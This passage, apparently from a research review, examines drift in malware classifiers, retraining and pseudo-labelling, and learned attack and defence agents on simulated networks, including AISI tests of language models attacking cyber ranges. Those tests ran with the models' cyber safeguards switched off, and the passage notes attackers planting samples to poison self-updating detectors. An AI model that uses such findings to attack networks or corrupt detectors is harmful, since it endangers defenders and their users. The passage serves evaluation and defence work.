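| Neural network | 97.2% | 56.6% | 47.6% | 64.4% |
| XGBoost | 97.1% | 55.8% | 42.8% | 68.1% |
| Support vector machine | 95.0% | 52.9% | 41.9% | 69.9% |

The decline was uneven. Scores fell sharply from 2016 to 2017, were higher in 2019–2022 than in 2018, and fell sharply again from 2023 to 2024. Part of this pattern may come from the data, because Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps but found too little malware in some years, including 2017, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Such a label shift lowers F1 by itself. However, the share of malware that a model misses does not depend on the mix, and for LightGBM it rose from under 2% to 51% in 2016–17 and 64% in 2018–25. The collection is about 37% malware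 overall, which also breaks the rule about realistic proportions, so its F1 scores are probably higher than they would be on an ordinary selection of apps.

LightGBM's AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.74 in 2016–17 and was 0.78 in 2018–25, so it ranked many malicious apps below harmless ones. Moving the alarm threshold would therefore not fully restore its performance.

Changes in malware seem to have hurt the classifiers more than changes in harmless software did. LightGBM's false alarm rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3%, and Haque and colleagues think harmless apps behaved more consistently over the years. Alam and colleagues found that models were less confident about malware than about harmless apps on two other Android datasets. Kalný and colleagues cite an earlier Android study in which harmless samples had very little effect on the loss of performance.

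A low false alarm rate, though, is weak evidence that harmless software stayed the same. A classifier that labels most unfamiliar apps harmless will raise few false alarms even if harmless apps change a lot, and it will also miss new malware. The plant detectors made the opposite error, treating unfamiliar readings as attacks.

Kalný and colleagues used the newer EMBER2024 dataset to test whether changes in a Windows malware classifier's rules are a sign of drift. For six malware families, they trained a new decision tree in each time window and compared how heavily successive trees relied on each feature. With two-month windows, changes in this reliance correlated with a later loss of accuracy for every pair of families. No single measure was best for all pairs, and the method still requires labelled samples from every window to train the new trees.

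### Expert labels for selected samples

The obvious remedy is to retrain on recent samples, but someone has to label those samples. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the earlier study, reports that performance may be inconsistent over time even with regular retraining.

Active learning reduces labelling work by choosing which new samples an expert should label. In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) compared eight ways of choosing samples, using Android apps from 2020 to 2022 and Windows files from the 2017 and 2018 EMBER releases. They updated the classifier every quarter on Android and every month on Windows, fixed the false alarm rate at 1%, and kept all the old data at each update. How much old data to keep is a trade-off that has its own theory.

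The table gives average F1 scores for a random forest, another model built from many decision trees. "Most uncertain" means the samples the classifier was least sure about. BADGE selects samples that are both uncertain and different from one another.

| Labels used for updates | Android | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 78.1% | 66.3% |
| Expert labels for 1%, chosen at random | 78.0% | 76.7% |
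| Expert labels for 1%, most uncertain | 78.4% | 68.3% |
| Expert labels for 1%, chosen by BADGE | 80.1% | 78.3% |
| Expert labels for 10%, chosen by BADGE | 84.4% | 90.3% |
| Correct labels for all new samples | 86.1% | 91.4% |

With 10% of the labels, BADGE came within two points of full labelling on both systems. Labelling 10% is still a lot of work. The Android test set has 137,500 apps in ten quarterly batches, so experts would have to label about 1,375 apps a quarter.

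The choice of samples matters more with smaller budgets, but no selection method is a safe default for every dataset. With a 1% budget on Windows, choosing the most uncertain files worked much worse than choosing at random, and some methods did worse than no retraining. Minnei and colleagues explain that a very small selection can be unrepresentative of the new data. Alam and colleagues got the opposite result on Android apps from 2020 and 2021, with 50 expert labels a month, or about 4% of the new apps. Choosing the most uncertain apps gave an F1 of 81.3%, compared with 62.5% for random selection.

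### Labels from the model itself

Pseudo-labelling doesn't require an expert to label new samples. The classifier labels them itself, and the samples it is most confident about become training data for the next version. This can work if drift is gradual, because most of this month's samples still resemble last month's, so most of the labels will be right.

Wrong labels can accumulate when a classifier is retrained on its own labels, a problem researchers call self-poisoning. Suppose that a new malware family produces 100 samples a month and the classifier confidently labels 20 of them harmless. Retraining then adds 20 malicious files to the harmless examples. The next version is more confident that such files are harmless and might mislabel 40 of the next 100, which would reinforce the mistake when it is retrained. Nothing corrects the mistake because the only new labels come from the model.

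Alam and colleagues report very high error rates for some earlier self-updating methods. Adaptive random forest, for example, flagged an average of 92% of the harmless files in EMBER, whereas models without updates flagged 3% to 6%. On a set of PDF files, it missed 80% of the malware.

Their own method, ADAPT, has several safeguards. Each month it goes through these steps:

1. It selects confident predictions, with separate thresholds for malware and harmless software.
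2. It creates variants of the training samples by replacing some features with values from other samples of the same class. It keeps a variant only if the current model gives it the original label.
3. It blends pairs of samples and, where the model allows it, their labels. This makes the model less overconfident, so its confidence is a better guide to which labels are correct.
4. It retrains on the original labelled data, the pseudo-labelled samples and the artificial ones.

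The thresholds in step 1 follow the model's average confidence. If τ is the base threshold for a class, μ the model's average confidence in its predictions of that class and λ a number between 0 and 1, the updated threshold is

τ′ = λμ + (1 − λ)τ.

For example, with τ = 0.70, μ = 0.60 and λ = 0.2, the threshold falls to 0.68, so drifted malware can still enter the training data even though the model's confidence in it has dropped.

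On APIGraph, an Android dataset, the base thresholds were 0.96 to 0.98 for harmless apps and 0.63 to 0.70 for malware. Alam and colleagues would rather mislabel a harmless app as malware than the reverse, because malware labeled "harmless" would teach the model to miss similar malware. Makers of harmless apps, by contrast, have no reason to evade detection.

The next table gives their F1 scores for XGBoost without updates, with ADAPT, and with correct labels for all new samples. The Android dataset from 2019–2021 uses DREBIN's features.

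| Dataset | Test period | No updates | ADAPT | All correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android, DREBIN features | July 2020–December 2021 | 44.9% | 57.1% | 68.3% |
| Android, APIGraph | July 2013–December 2018 | 66.5% | 73.2% | 85.5% |
| Windows, BODMAS | April–September 2020 | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Windows, EMBER | February–December 2018 | 92.3% | 93.5% | 93.1% |
| PDF files | six weeks in 2012 | 97.9% | 98.6% | 99.2% |

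ADAPT helped most where drift was strong, but in those cases it still scored more than ten points below full labelling. On APIGraph, it wrongly labelled a growing share of harmless apps as malware, especially after four years, and XGBoost's average false alarm rate was 2.3% with ADAPT, compared with 1.0% without updates. An attacker could also plant samples to mislead ADAPT, and Alam and colleagues leave defences against this to future work.

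Minnei and colleagues, by contrast, found that updating with pseudo-labels and no expert labels was generally worse than not updating. When the most confident 10% of new samples received pseudo-labels, F1 on Windows fell from 66.3% to 60.3%, and with 80% it fell to 56.1%. They tested simple confidence thresholds without ADAPT's other safeguards, which may explain much of the difference. ADAPT also had expert help at the start, because Alam and colleagues tuned its settings on labelled validation data, in most cases from the weeks or months after the training period.

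### Combining both under a label budget

Pseudo-labels are safer once a few expert labels have brought the model up to date. Minnei and colleagues therefore start each update by retraining the model with the expert labels. The improved model then labels some of the remaining samples, and they retrain it again with both kinds of label.

Combining expert labels with pseudo-labels beat expert labels alone when experts labelled less than about 2% of the new samples. The best results came from BADGE, with 1% expert labels and 20% pseudo-labels on Android, and 2% expert labels and 10% pseudo-labels on Windows. When experts labelled more samples, their labels were usually sufficient, and errors in the pseudo-labels could cancel out the benefit of adding them. The gains with few expert labels may be somewhat overstated, because Minnei and colleagues chose the best pseudo-label settings by their test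 scores.

Alam and colleagues found only small gains when they added ADAPT to 50 expert labels a month. F1 rose from 81.3% to 81.7% on the data with DREBIN's features and from 88.7% to 89.4% on APIGraph. (They tuned the models separately for this experiment, so these scores are not directly comparable with those in the table above.) On APIGraph, the share of missed malware fell from 15.8% to 9.6% but the false alarm rate rose from 0.4% to 0.8%, so F1 changed little.

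### Retraining only after a drift alarm

Another way to save effort is to retrain only when the data have changed. Berruz Chungata and colleagues tested this on 23,190 Android malware samples from five families, which they sorted by date into batches of 50. Their best trigger was a one-class support vector machine, a model that draws a boundary around the bulk of a batch without using labels. If n_out samples fall outside the boundary and n_in fall inside, the trigger calculates

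r = n_out / n_in.

When r for a new batch differs from the previous value by more than a set amount, the system retrains the classifier and redraws the boundary.

A neural network classifier averaged 82.5% accuracy without retraining, 96.7% when retrained on every batch and 94.9% when retrained only after drift alarms. Waiting for an alarm avoided more than 65% of the retrainings. It should also reduce labelling, because only batches that set off the alarm need labels.

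These accuracies are likely higher than a working system would achieve. The classifiers only had to tell one malware family from another, so the scores are weak evidence of how well they would separate malware from harmless apps. Part of each retrained model's test data came from the same batch as its training data, so the model was not out of date for that part. Berruz Chungata and colleagues also tuned the classifiers on the test data, and they describe the results as an upper bound. The comparison between the three schedules is more informative than the scores, since all three had these advantages.

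### Rules based on behaviour

Classifiers need retraining when their features lose their meaning, so features that change more slowly could reduce that need. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) used reports of what Windows programs did in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running suspicious files safely. The reports' behavioural features include the files a program creates and the processes it starts. The data came from BODMAS and covered about 50,000 malicious and 41,000 harmless programs. Training used data from September 2019, and testing used data from the following twelve months.

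In a trial on 1,000 reports, Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro recognised 96% of the malware but also flagged 8.8% of the harmless programs. This was not accurate enough to use the model on its own, so Saul and colleagues asked it to write detection rules based on the 4,307 malware samples from the first month. Of the 13,998 rules it produced, they kept the 8,648 that worked properly and flagged none of that month's 7,006 harmless programs.

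They then grouped similar rules. A program that matches no rule counts as harmless, and one that matches more than six groups counts as malware. The language model decides the cases in between. The full system, Trident, takes a majority vote among these rules, the language model and a conventional set of decision trees that uses static features. It has a special procedure for ties.

| Detector | New expert labels after the first month | Recall | False alarm rate |
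|---|---|---|---|
| Static decision trees | none | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| Static decision trees, retrained monthly | 1% of the previous month's samples | 95.8% | 0.08% |
| Rules and language model | none | 93.6% | 0.24% |
| Trident | none | 96.4% | 0.03% |

The static trees and the rules had the same average recall, but their recall changed differently over time. For malware families present in the training data, the static trees missed less than 5% of samples in each of the first nine test months, then between 11% and 15% in the last three. The rules with the language model missed between 3% and 7% throughout. They also missed less malware from new families than the trees did in 11 of the 12 months. Saul and colleagues argue that a malware author can easily change how a file looks but has more trouble finding a new way to do the same harm.

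Some malware detects the sandbox and stays inactive, and other samples crash, so their behavioural reports contain little for a rule to match. The static trees still work in such cases, which is a reason to combine the methods. Running a sample can also take five minutes or more.

The static trees may also have been a weak baseline, because Saul and colleagues trained them on a single month of data and set a strict alarm threshold. Alam and colleagues trained XGBoost on three months of BODMAS data, and its F1 averaged 99.2% from April to September 2020, which includes the months when the static trees in the Trident study got worse. The two studies used different subsets of the data and different thresholds, but the contrast suggests that more training data could have prevented some of the decline.

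The language model's training data run to January 2025, years after the test samples appeared, so they may have included information about this malware. Saul and colleagues checked whether this mattered by generating new rules from 4,307 malware samples first seen in 2026 and testing them on 589 others from the same year. Recall was 93.9%, close to the 94.2% that the rules alone achieved on BODMAS, so prior exposure to the samples probably does not explain the result. But they had no harmless programs from 2026 on which to measure false alarms, and because the rules and test samples came from the same year, the test did not measure how quickly the rules go out of date.

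## Attack agents on a network whose addresses have changed

Malware classifiers lose accuracy partly because attackers keep writing new programs. Learned attackers have a similar problem because administrators keep changing the networks they attack. One of the smallest such changes is renumbering, which gives hosts and subnets (the sections that make up a network) new IP addresses but leaves every machine's job, software and connections the same. Ondřej and colleagues used NetSecGame to test how well different kinds of attack agent cope with this change alone.

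### One network, six sets of addresses

The simulated company has five client machines and five servers on separate subnets, and a firewall limits which servers the clients can reach. The attacker starts on a randomly chosen client machine. It wins if, within 100 steps, it finds certain data on a server and copies them to a machine outside the company. No defender responds. The attacker gets 100 points for winning and loses one for each step, so a win in 30 steps gives a return of about 70, while a run that never succeeds usually ends at around −100 or below.

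Six versions of this network differ only in their addresses. Five were for training and the sixth for testing.

Every action an agent takes includes addresses. To search for data, for example, it must specify which machine to search and from where. Ondřej and colleagues count 1,034 such specific actions in the network, and renumbering changes the addresses in nearly all of them. An agent trained on five versions may learn a policy based on the machines' roles, such as "go to the host that runs the database", but it may instead memorise five separate routes. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) describes this risk as agents memorising their training environment.

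### How the agents choose

The traditional agents in the study use Q-learning. They estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in situation s and choosing well afterwards. After each step, the agent corrects its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where r is the reward, s′ is the new situation, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, γ discounts later rewards and α sets the size of the correction. Once trained, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. If the agent keeps its estimates in a table that includes addresses, a new address means a blank entry. A neural network will produce an estimate anyway, but it may be a poor one.

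Two of the traditional designs, DQN and DDQN, use neural networks. DDQN receives a text description of the situation, including addresses, which a pretrained language encoder turns into a list of numbers. DQN receives 12 numbers for each possible action, none of which is an address. They include how many services the source machine runs and whether the attacker already controls the target. One variant of DQN also keeps a separate memory of its successful moves and learns from them more often.

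The conceptual agent also uses Q-learning, but fixed rules first replace each address with a description of the machine's role, such as "internal host, under control, offers remote login". The agent learns and chooses using only these descriptions. A second set of rules then matches its choice to a real machine, typically picking one at random if several fit.

Two other agents use meta-learning. They receive the same 12 numbers as DQN, but their training prepares them to learn more later. In the method called MAML, let θ be the agent's parameters and Lᵢ(θ) its loss, a measure of how badly it does, on version i of the network. A short round of practice changes the parameters to

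θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ),

where ∇Lᵢ(θ) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training then adjusts θ to make the sum of the losses after practice, Lᵢ(θᵢ′), as small as possible. It looks for a good starting point for learning, which need not be a good policy in itself. Reptile, a cheaper method, simply moves θ part of the way towards each θᵢ′.

The remaining agents use a language model. ReAct gives gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a prompt with the rules of the game, the current situation, examples of valid actions and the last ten actions with their outcomes. The model, which gets no training in the game, reasons about the situation and then chooses an action. LLM-BERT keeps the reasoning step, but smaller models choose the action. Ondřej and colleagues trained these smaller models on recordings of ReAct playing the five training versions of the game.

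### Results on the sixth version

The table gives averages for each agent. A dash means that the paper's tables and text give no comparable figure.

| Agent | Win rate, seen versions | Win rate, unseen version | Return, unseen | Steps, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 6.0% | −100.9 | 98.5 |
| DQN | 25.2% | 2.1% | −106.7 | 99.0 |
| DQN with success memory | 35.4% | 3.1% | −104.5 | 97.8 |
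| DDQN | 100% | 0% | −99.0 | 100 |
| Conceptual agent | 95% in four of five training runs | 65.5% | 62.0 (different scale) | 67.1 |
| MAML | 35–42% | 40.0% | −50.8 | 84.8 |
| Reptile | – | 2.8% | −105.9 | 98.9 |
| ReAct | – | 95.1% | 63.9 | 31.2 |
| LLM-BERT | 52.2% | 51.6% | −6.5 | 57.7 |

LLM-BERT is the only agent with a tabulated return and number of steps for a seen version of the network. Renumbering hardly changed its win rate, but its average run grew from 39.7 to 57.7 steps and its return fell from 12.5 to −6.5. Even its successful runs took 29 steps instead of 13. The win rate alone therefore doesn't show how much renumbering hurt this agent, and on a network with an active defender, the extra steps might have led to fewer wins.

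The conceptual agent's return of 62.0 is not comparable with ReAct's slightly higher one. It seems to be a tenth of the 620.8 points that the agent earned under its own reward scheme, which gives 1,000 points for a win. The agent's wins took 49.9 steps on average, so under the common scheme they would earn about 50 points each, while a run that times out would lose about 110. With 65.5% wins, its average return would be about −5, close to LLM-BERT's.

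### How much of the damage came from the addresses

DDQN is the clearest case of dependence on addresses. Ondřej and colleagues took situations from the same network under four address ranges and plotted the numbers that DDQN's encoder produced. The numbers formed four separate clusters, so the encoder represented the same situation differently when the addresses changed. DDQN also has one output for each entry in a fixed list of actions. If renumbering changes the order of that list, the outputs would correspond to the wrong actions. The size of the drop in win rate is uncertain because the paper reports a 100% win rate in all five training versions, but its later analysis of the agent's behaviour gives a win rate of zero on a version seen in training.

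Memorised addresses are unlikely to explain DQN's drop on the sixth version. Renumbering leaves its 12 inputs unchanged, so an agent that had learned the task well should have played that version much like the other five. The seen figures in the table come from separate agents that trained on only one version. These agents won 48% and 52% of their episodes late in training, when they still made some random moves, but only 25% and 35% in tests without such moves, even though the addresses stayed the same. The random moves may have helped them escape loops. In the behavioural analysis, the simpler variant also did worse than random choice on a seen version. Weak learning therefore seems to explain at least part of the drop, which Ondřej and colleagues treat as a failure to generalise.

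The conceptual agent transferred best among those that learned in the game, which supports describing machines by role. Graph-based defenders similarly describe hosts by their place in the network. But the conceptual agent's win rate still fell from 95% to 65.5%, which should not have happened if its descriptions contained no trace of the addresses. One possible reason is that training stopped as soon as a test reached 95%, so that score may have been partly luck. Another is that the descriptions number the machines in sequence (host 0, host 1), so the order in which the agent lists them may still matter.

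An agent that uses role descriptions depends on the installed software much as DDQN depends on addresses. The descriptions include the services that a machine offers, so if administrators installed a new service on every machine, many descriptions would change and the agent's table would have no entries for the new ones.

MAML's win rate on the sixth version, 40%, is within the range it reached by the end of training, so renumbering seems to have had little effect on its performance, but it had never learned the task very well. Practice on the new version can't fully explain why MAML did better than DQN, because Reptile also practised, had the same inputs and type of network, and still did worse than random choice. MAML also trained on 100,000 episodes, compared with DQN's 5,000. Ondřej and colleagues suggest that more varied training tasks or more practice might improve MAML, and the GAP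 framework combines meta-learning with randomised hosts.

ReAct lost only 13 of its 263 runs. In 12 of those losses, it kept proposing invalid actions until it used up its allowance, and it repeated itself more in losing runs than in winning ones. These failures probably have more to do with how the model interacts with the game than with the new addresses. ReAct's average win rate was 95%, with an uncertainty of only about 1.3 points over the 263 runs. The paper gives the rate as 95% ± 22 and suggests that the wide spread is a sign of sensitivity to chance, but any series of wins and losses with 95% wins has a standard deviation of √(0.95 × 0.05), or about 22 points.

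### Unequal conditions

The agents were not tested under equal conditions, and Ondřej and colleagues warn against attributing the performance differences to any single component. Only MAML and Reptile could update their parameters on the sixth version, where MAML had 150 practice episodes before its 350 test episodes. An intruder would rarely get 150 attempts at a real company, so this result is best read as showing what adaptation can do when an attacker can practice many times. However, MAML's target varied from episode to episode, which may have made its task harder.

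The conceptual agent trained for 331,000 episodes and had hand-written rules that removed pointless actions from its choices. DDQN needed the complete list of actions in advance, which a real attacker would not have.

ReAct had the largest advantage in prior knowledge, because its language model was trained on a great deal of text, presumably including text about how company networks work. The training text may even have included material about NetSecGame itself, which is public software. Using this knowledge takes a lot of computation, because ReAct calls a very large model for every decision, while DQN only runs a small network over its 12 numbers. Ondřej and colleagues rate the computation required as high for ReAct and low for DQN, but they did not measure it.

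ReAct did not train on the five training versions, so all six were equally new to it. Its 95% score therefore measures how well a general model handles an unfamiliar network, whereas the other agents' scores measure how well training on five networks carries over to another. ReAct's win rate varied considerably among the five training versions, so results from a single test version are weak evidence for an exact ranking. All six versions also share one layout, so the experiment does not show how any of these agents would cope with a new one.

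### General-purpose models as attackers

Renumbering a network may stop an attacker trained on particular addresses, but it offers defenders little protection against a language model that works out its next step from what it has just discovered. That weakness matters more as general-purpose models improve. The language model in the NetSecGame study dates from 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, AISI found that later models substantially exceeded that trend.

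A similar experiment with security puzzles suggests that language models cope well with new names but less well with deeper changes. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) automatically rewrote 16 puzzles, each a small program with a deliberate weakness, so that the same solution still worked. Each puzzle had 24 versions, including the original. The researchers gave each of 13 language-model set-ups five runs at every version.

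Renaming the program's variables and functions made little difference by itself. Adding several kinds of irrelevant code together reduced the average score to 64%, and renaming as well reduced it to 56%. When an automatic tool disguised the whole program, the score fell to 28%. A model can therefore be robust to one change but not another, and several changes together can do more harm than each one alone. Honarvar and colleagues chose puzzles that strong models could already solve, so the drops reflect the rewriting and not the difficulty of the originals. But each puzzle involves a single program, and a network may pose different problems.

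AISI tests models on whole simulated networks, called ranges. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges, a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose steadily as the models received more computation per attempt, with no sign of levelling off. In July 2026, AISI noted that its ranges still lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts.

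AISI's later range, Zero Energy, has much stronger security and no deliberately planted route to the target. According to its report *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), these two OpenAI models reached the target every time they finished a run, whereas an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, had no successes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI spent five months building the range, and both models solved it the first time AISI tested them. This is strong evidence that general-purpose models can attack a network without having trained on it.

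The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the public versions. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists other limits. The range had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. A configuration error gave the models better initial access than AISI intended. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, unlike most company networks.

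Zero Energy is also a single network. GPT-6.2 Astra won there twelve times out of twelve, which shows that it is reliable on that network but not how its success would change if the addresses, layout or software were different. To measure that, AISI would need to run the same models on systematically altered versions of the range, as Ondřej and colleagues did with NetSecGame. *NASimJax* (2026) already generates many different networks and tests how well attack agents trained by reinforcement learning transfer to unseen ones.

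A defender that responds during the attack may hinder these models more than new addresses do. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested language-model attackers on several sets of practice networks. With no active defender, the attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time. When another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, defended the network, it kept the attacker out of all 15 hosts in one scenario and reduced the number of compromised hosts by 45% in another.

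## Simulated network defenders facing new networks and new attackers

Like the attackers in NetSecGame, learned defenders that act on a network may encounter a different network from the one they trained on. They may also face an unfamiliar attacker. Much of the evidence on both problems comes from the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions run by a defence research partnership of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The challenges all use a simulator called CybORG, in which one program attacks a network and another defends it.

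### How the CAGE games work

The second challenge, CAGE 2, has 13 hosts on three subnets. The attacker starts on one of five user machines and tries to reach the operational server, which runs a critical service. Each turn, the defender can examine a host, remove malicious programs from it, restore it from a clean copy, start one of seven kinds of decoy service on it, or do nothing. Removal fails once the attacker has full control of a host. Restoring always works but interrupts the host's users.

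The defender sees only a string of bits, with a fixed number for each host, that record signs of intrusion. These bits can differ from the true state of the network because some intrusions leave no sign and the simulated users set off false alerts.

All rewards are penalties, so a perfect game scores 0. King and colleagues list the penalties as 0.1 a turn for each compromised user machine, 1 for each compromised server, 10 for the operational server, and 1 each time the defender restores a host. If an intruder could only stay on one user machine, restoring that machine would improve the score only if the intruder would otherwise remain for more than ten turns. But the intruder may spread, so restoring the machine sooner can improve the score.

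CAGE 2 has two active scripted attackers. B-line knows the network in advance and heads straight for the operational server, while Meander takes over each subnet before moving to the next. A defender's total score is the sum of its average scores against both attackers in games of 30, 50 and 100 turns. A defender that does nothing scores about −3,112, and one that acts at random scores about −2,016. The winning entry, CardiffUni, scored −54.57.

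CAGE 4 is larger than CAGE 2. Five agents each defend part of the network, and the number of hosts varies from game to game. Its penalties mostly reflect work that the simulated users cannot do, so its scores cannot be compared with CAGE 2 scores.

### Small changes to a familiar network

*Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of how such defenders cope with change. The team, from Apple, had taken second place in CAGE 2, and it ran its six entries on three altered versions of the network without retraining them. All six used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. The best, Multi-Ensemble, let 37 trained models vote on each action.

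The first alteration swapped the names of four user machines, so that each name now belonged to a machine with a different operating system. It also changed the order in which the attacker discovered hosts. The second swapped the names of two servers. The third opened extra routes from the user machines to the servers without changing the hosts.

| Defender | Original network | User machines swapped | Servers swapped | Extra routes |
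|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Ensemble | −57.1 | −166.2 | −172.3 | −71.2 |
| Ensemble | −58.6 | −147.2 | −183.6 | −74.1 |
| Transfer Learning | −69.9 | −131.9 | −132.4 | −87.6 |
| Transfer Learning with embedding | −72.3 | −166.2 | −172.5 | −103.5 |
| Tuned PPO | −73.4 | −95.2 | −165.6 | −74.3 |
| Hierarchical PPO | −120.2 | −176.9 | −255.6 | −117.4 |

The altered networks were not inherently much harder to defend. A simple rule that restores suspicious hosts scored within a few per cent of its original result on all three, and so did doing nothing. The trained defenders did badly after the swaps because each input bit belongs to a named host, and they had learned separate responses for each name. Their choice of decoys also lowered their scores, because each kind of decoy works only on certain operating systems, and the ones they had learned to use no longer suited the swapped servers.

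Extra routes did less harm, and almost all of it came from B-line, which could use them. Wolk and colleagues consider extra routes the most realistic of the three changes, since a company usually knows its hosts but may not know every path between them.

### A less efficient attacker that did more damage

Wolk and colleagues also changed the attacker but kept the network the same. Meander does not normally attack a host that it has already compromised, even if the defender has since cleaned it. Their variant, RandomMeander, can attack any host again. It wastes turns on hosts it already controls, so it should be easier to beat. A defender that did nothing for 100 turns scored better against RandomMeander than against Meander (−794 instead of −972), but five of the six trained defenders scored worse.

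| Defender | Meander, 100 turns | RandomMeander, 100 turns | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Ensemble | −19.5 | −26.8 | 37.9% worse |
| Ensemble | −19.8 | −26.3 | 33.0% worse |
| Transfer Learning | −18.2 | −24.7 | 35.3% worse |
| Transfer Learning with embedding | −24.3 | −27.0 | 10.9% worse |
| Tuned PPO | −22.8 | −37.5 | 64.5% worse |
| Hierarchical PPO | −57.9 | −42.1 | 27.3% better |

The trained defenders did best against B-line, which follows nearly the same path every time, and worst against RandomMeander. The likely reason is that RandomMeander returns to hosts the defender has cleaned, which neither training attacker did in the same way. RandomMeander is also less predictable.

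The percentage changes can mislead. Transfer Learning with embedding lost only 10.9%, but it started from a lower score and finished level with the two ensembles, so it was no better at handling the new attacker. Hierarchical PPO improved but still finished last. The three defenders that lost between 33% and 38% dropped about seven points over 100 turns and remained far ahead of any untrained defender.

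### Why an added host breaks a fixed-length model

A conventional defender performs badly when names are swapped, but it can't work at all when a host is added. Suppose each of the 13 hosts supplies four bits and allows ten actions. The neural network then has 52 inputs and 130 outputs, and each unit in its first layer computes a weighted sum with one learned weight per input. A fourteenth host would add four inputs with no weights and ten actions with no outputs. A designer could reserve inputs and outputs for future hosts, but if they went unused throughout training, their weights would be useless when a host was added.

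A graph neural network avoids this by using the same weights for every host. The hosts are the nodes of a graph, and the connections between them are its edges. If h is the list of numbers that describes a host, and m is the average of the lists for that host and its direct neighbours, one layer computes

h′ = f(Wm + b),

where W and b are learned and f is a fixed nonlinear function. Two such layers let information travel two steps across the graph. Another shared function then gives each possible action on each host a score s, and the agent chooses an action on a host with probability

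e^s / (sum of e^s over all actions on all hosts).

A fourteenth host adds ten terms to the sum and needs no new weights. Reordering the hosts changes nothing, because the calculation doesn't use their positions in a list.

Entity-based methods apply the same idea without requiring a graph. *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Symes Thompson, 2024) describes the network as a collection of separate items and processes them with a Transformer, a neural network that accepts any number of items. After training on networks of one size but many layouts, the Transformer clearly beat a conventional fixed-input model. On a single network, the two did equally well. The paper also reports signs of zero-shot transfer to networks of other sizes.

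### Graph defenders on unseen networks

King and colleagues first tested their graph agents in Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator that generates random networks. Each agent trained on one network and then defended 50 new ones of the same size. A score of 1 means the attacker never compromised a host.

| Defender | 10 hosts | 20 hosts | 40 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional fixed-length model | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
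| Graph model with hosts in a fixed order | 0.42 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Earlier graph model with no fixed order | 0.74 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Their graph model, local information only | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Their graph model with a network-wide summary | 0.82 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

A graph alone is evidently not enough. The earlier model also had no fixed order and did about as well as the others in training, but it still failed on the larger networks. King and colleagues suspect that the cause was its learning method or the way it adds up information from all the hosts. They think their own agents did best with 40 hosts because a larger network produces more varied situations to learn from. However, there was only one training network for each size, so some of the variation between columns may be due to chance.

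In CAGE 2, the agent with the network-wide summary scored −60.14 on the original network, about 10% worse than CardiffUni and 5% worse than King and colleagues' own fixed-order version, so flexibility lowered the score slightly. Renumbering every host changed the flexible agents' scores by less than 2%, but the fixed-order version fell from −57.30 to −1,950.72, almost as bad as acting at random. Adding a single host made little difference. Both flexible agents struggled when eight user machines were added, though part of that loss is unavoidable because there are more machines to lose.

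A version of this design called KEEP came fifth overall in CAGE 4 and was the best entry that did not rely on hand-written rules. Since CAGE 4 varies the number of hosts in every game, this result is good evidence that KEEP can handle networks of different sizes. It is weaker evidence that KEEP can handle unfamiliar networks, because the same generator produces the training and test networks.

It is also unclear how varied KEEP's training was. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, found that KEEP's published training program uses a single network layout, but there is no evidence that this program produced the published agent. They also trained one agent on a fixed layout and another on fresh layouts. The fixed-layout agent was ahead at four earlier checkpoints but finished 70 points behind. One training run of each kind is too few to establish which kind of training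 works better.

### TERLA's fixed set of actions

TERLA, the method in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, also starts from a graph but condenses it into 70 numbers, however many hosts there are. The number of choices also stays constant, because the agent picks one of five general actions, such as "re-image the most compromised host", and a fixed rule finds the host that fits. If several hosts fit equally well, the rule selects the first one found, so the order of the hosts may still have some influence.

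The tests used CAGE 4, with 100 games of 500 turns for each type of defender.

| Defender | Average score |
|---|---|
| No defence | −6,650 |
| Random actions | −5,150 |
| Conventional PPO, one agent per segment | −2,825 |
| TERLA, one agent per segment | −2,773 |
| TERLA, one agent used in every segment | −2,048 |

On familiar segments, separate TERLA agents scored about as well as conventional ones. The 52-point difference is well within the noise, since scores varied by about 900 points from game to game, giving each average a standard error of about 90. TERLA acted on only 6% to 7% of turns, compared with about a third for conventional PPO.

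The shared agent's better score shows that one policy can defend segments of different sizes. But the agent had trained on all five segments, so the experiment does not show how well it would defend one it had never seen. King and colleagues' tests are stronger in this respect. Neither study used real software, unlike the cyber range trial with 37 virtual machines.

### New strategies and new abilities

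Renumbering need not affect a graph model's output, but the model must account for a new attacker, because the best response to an attack may change with the attacker's strategy.

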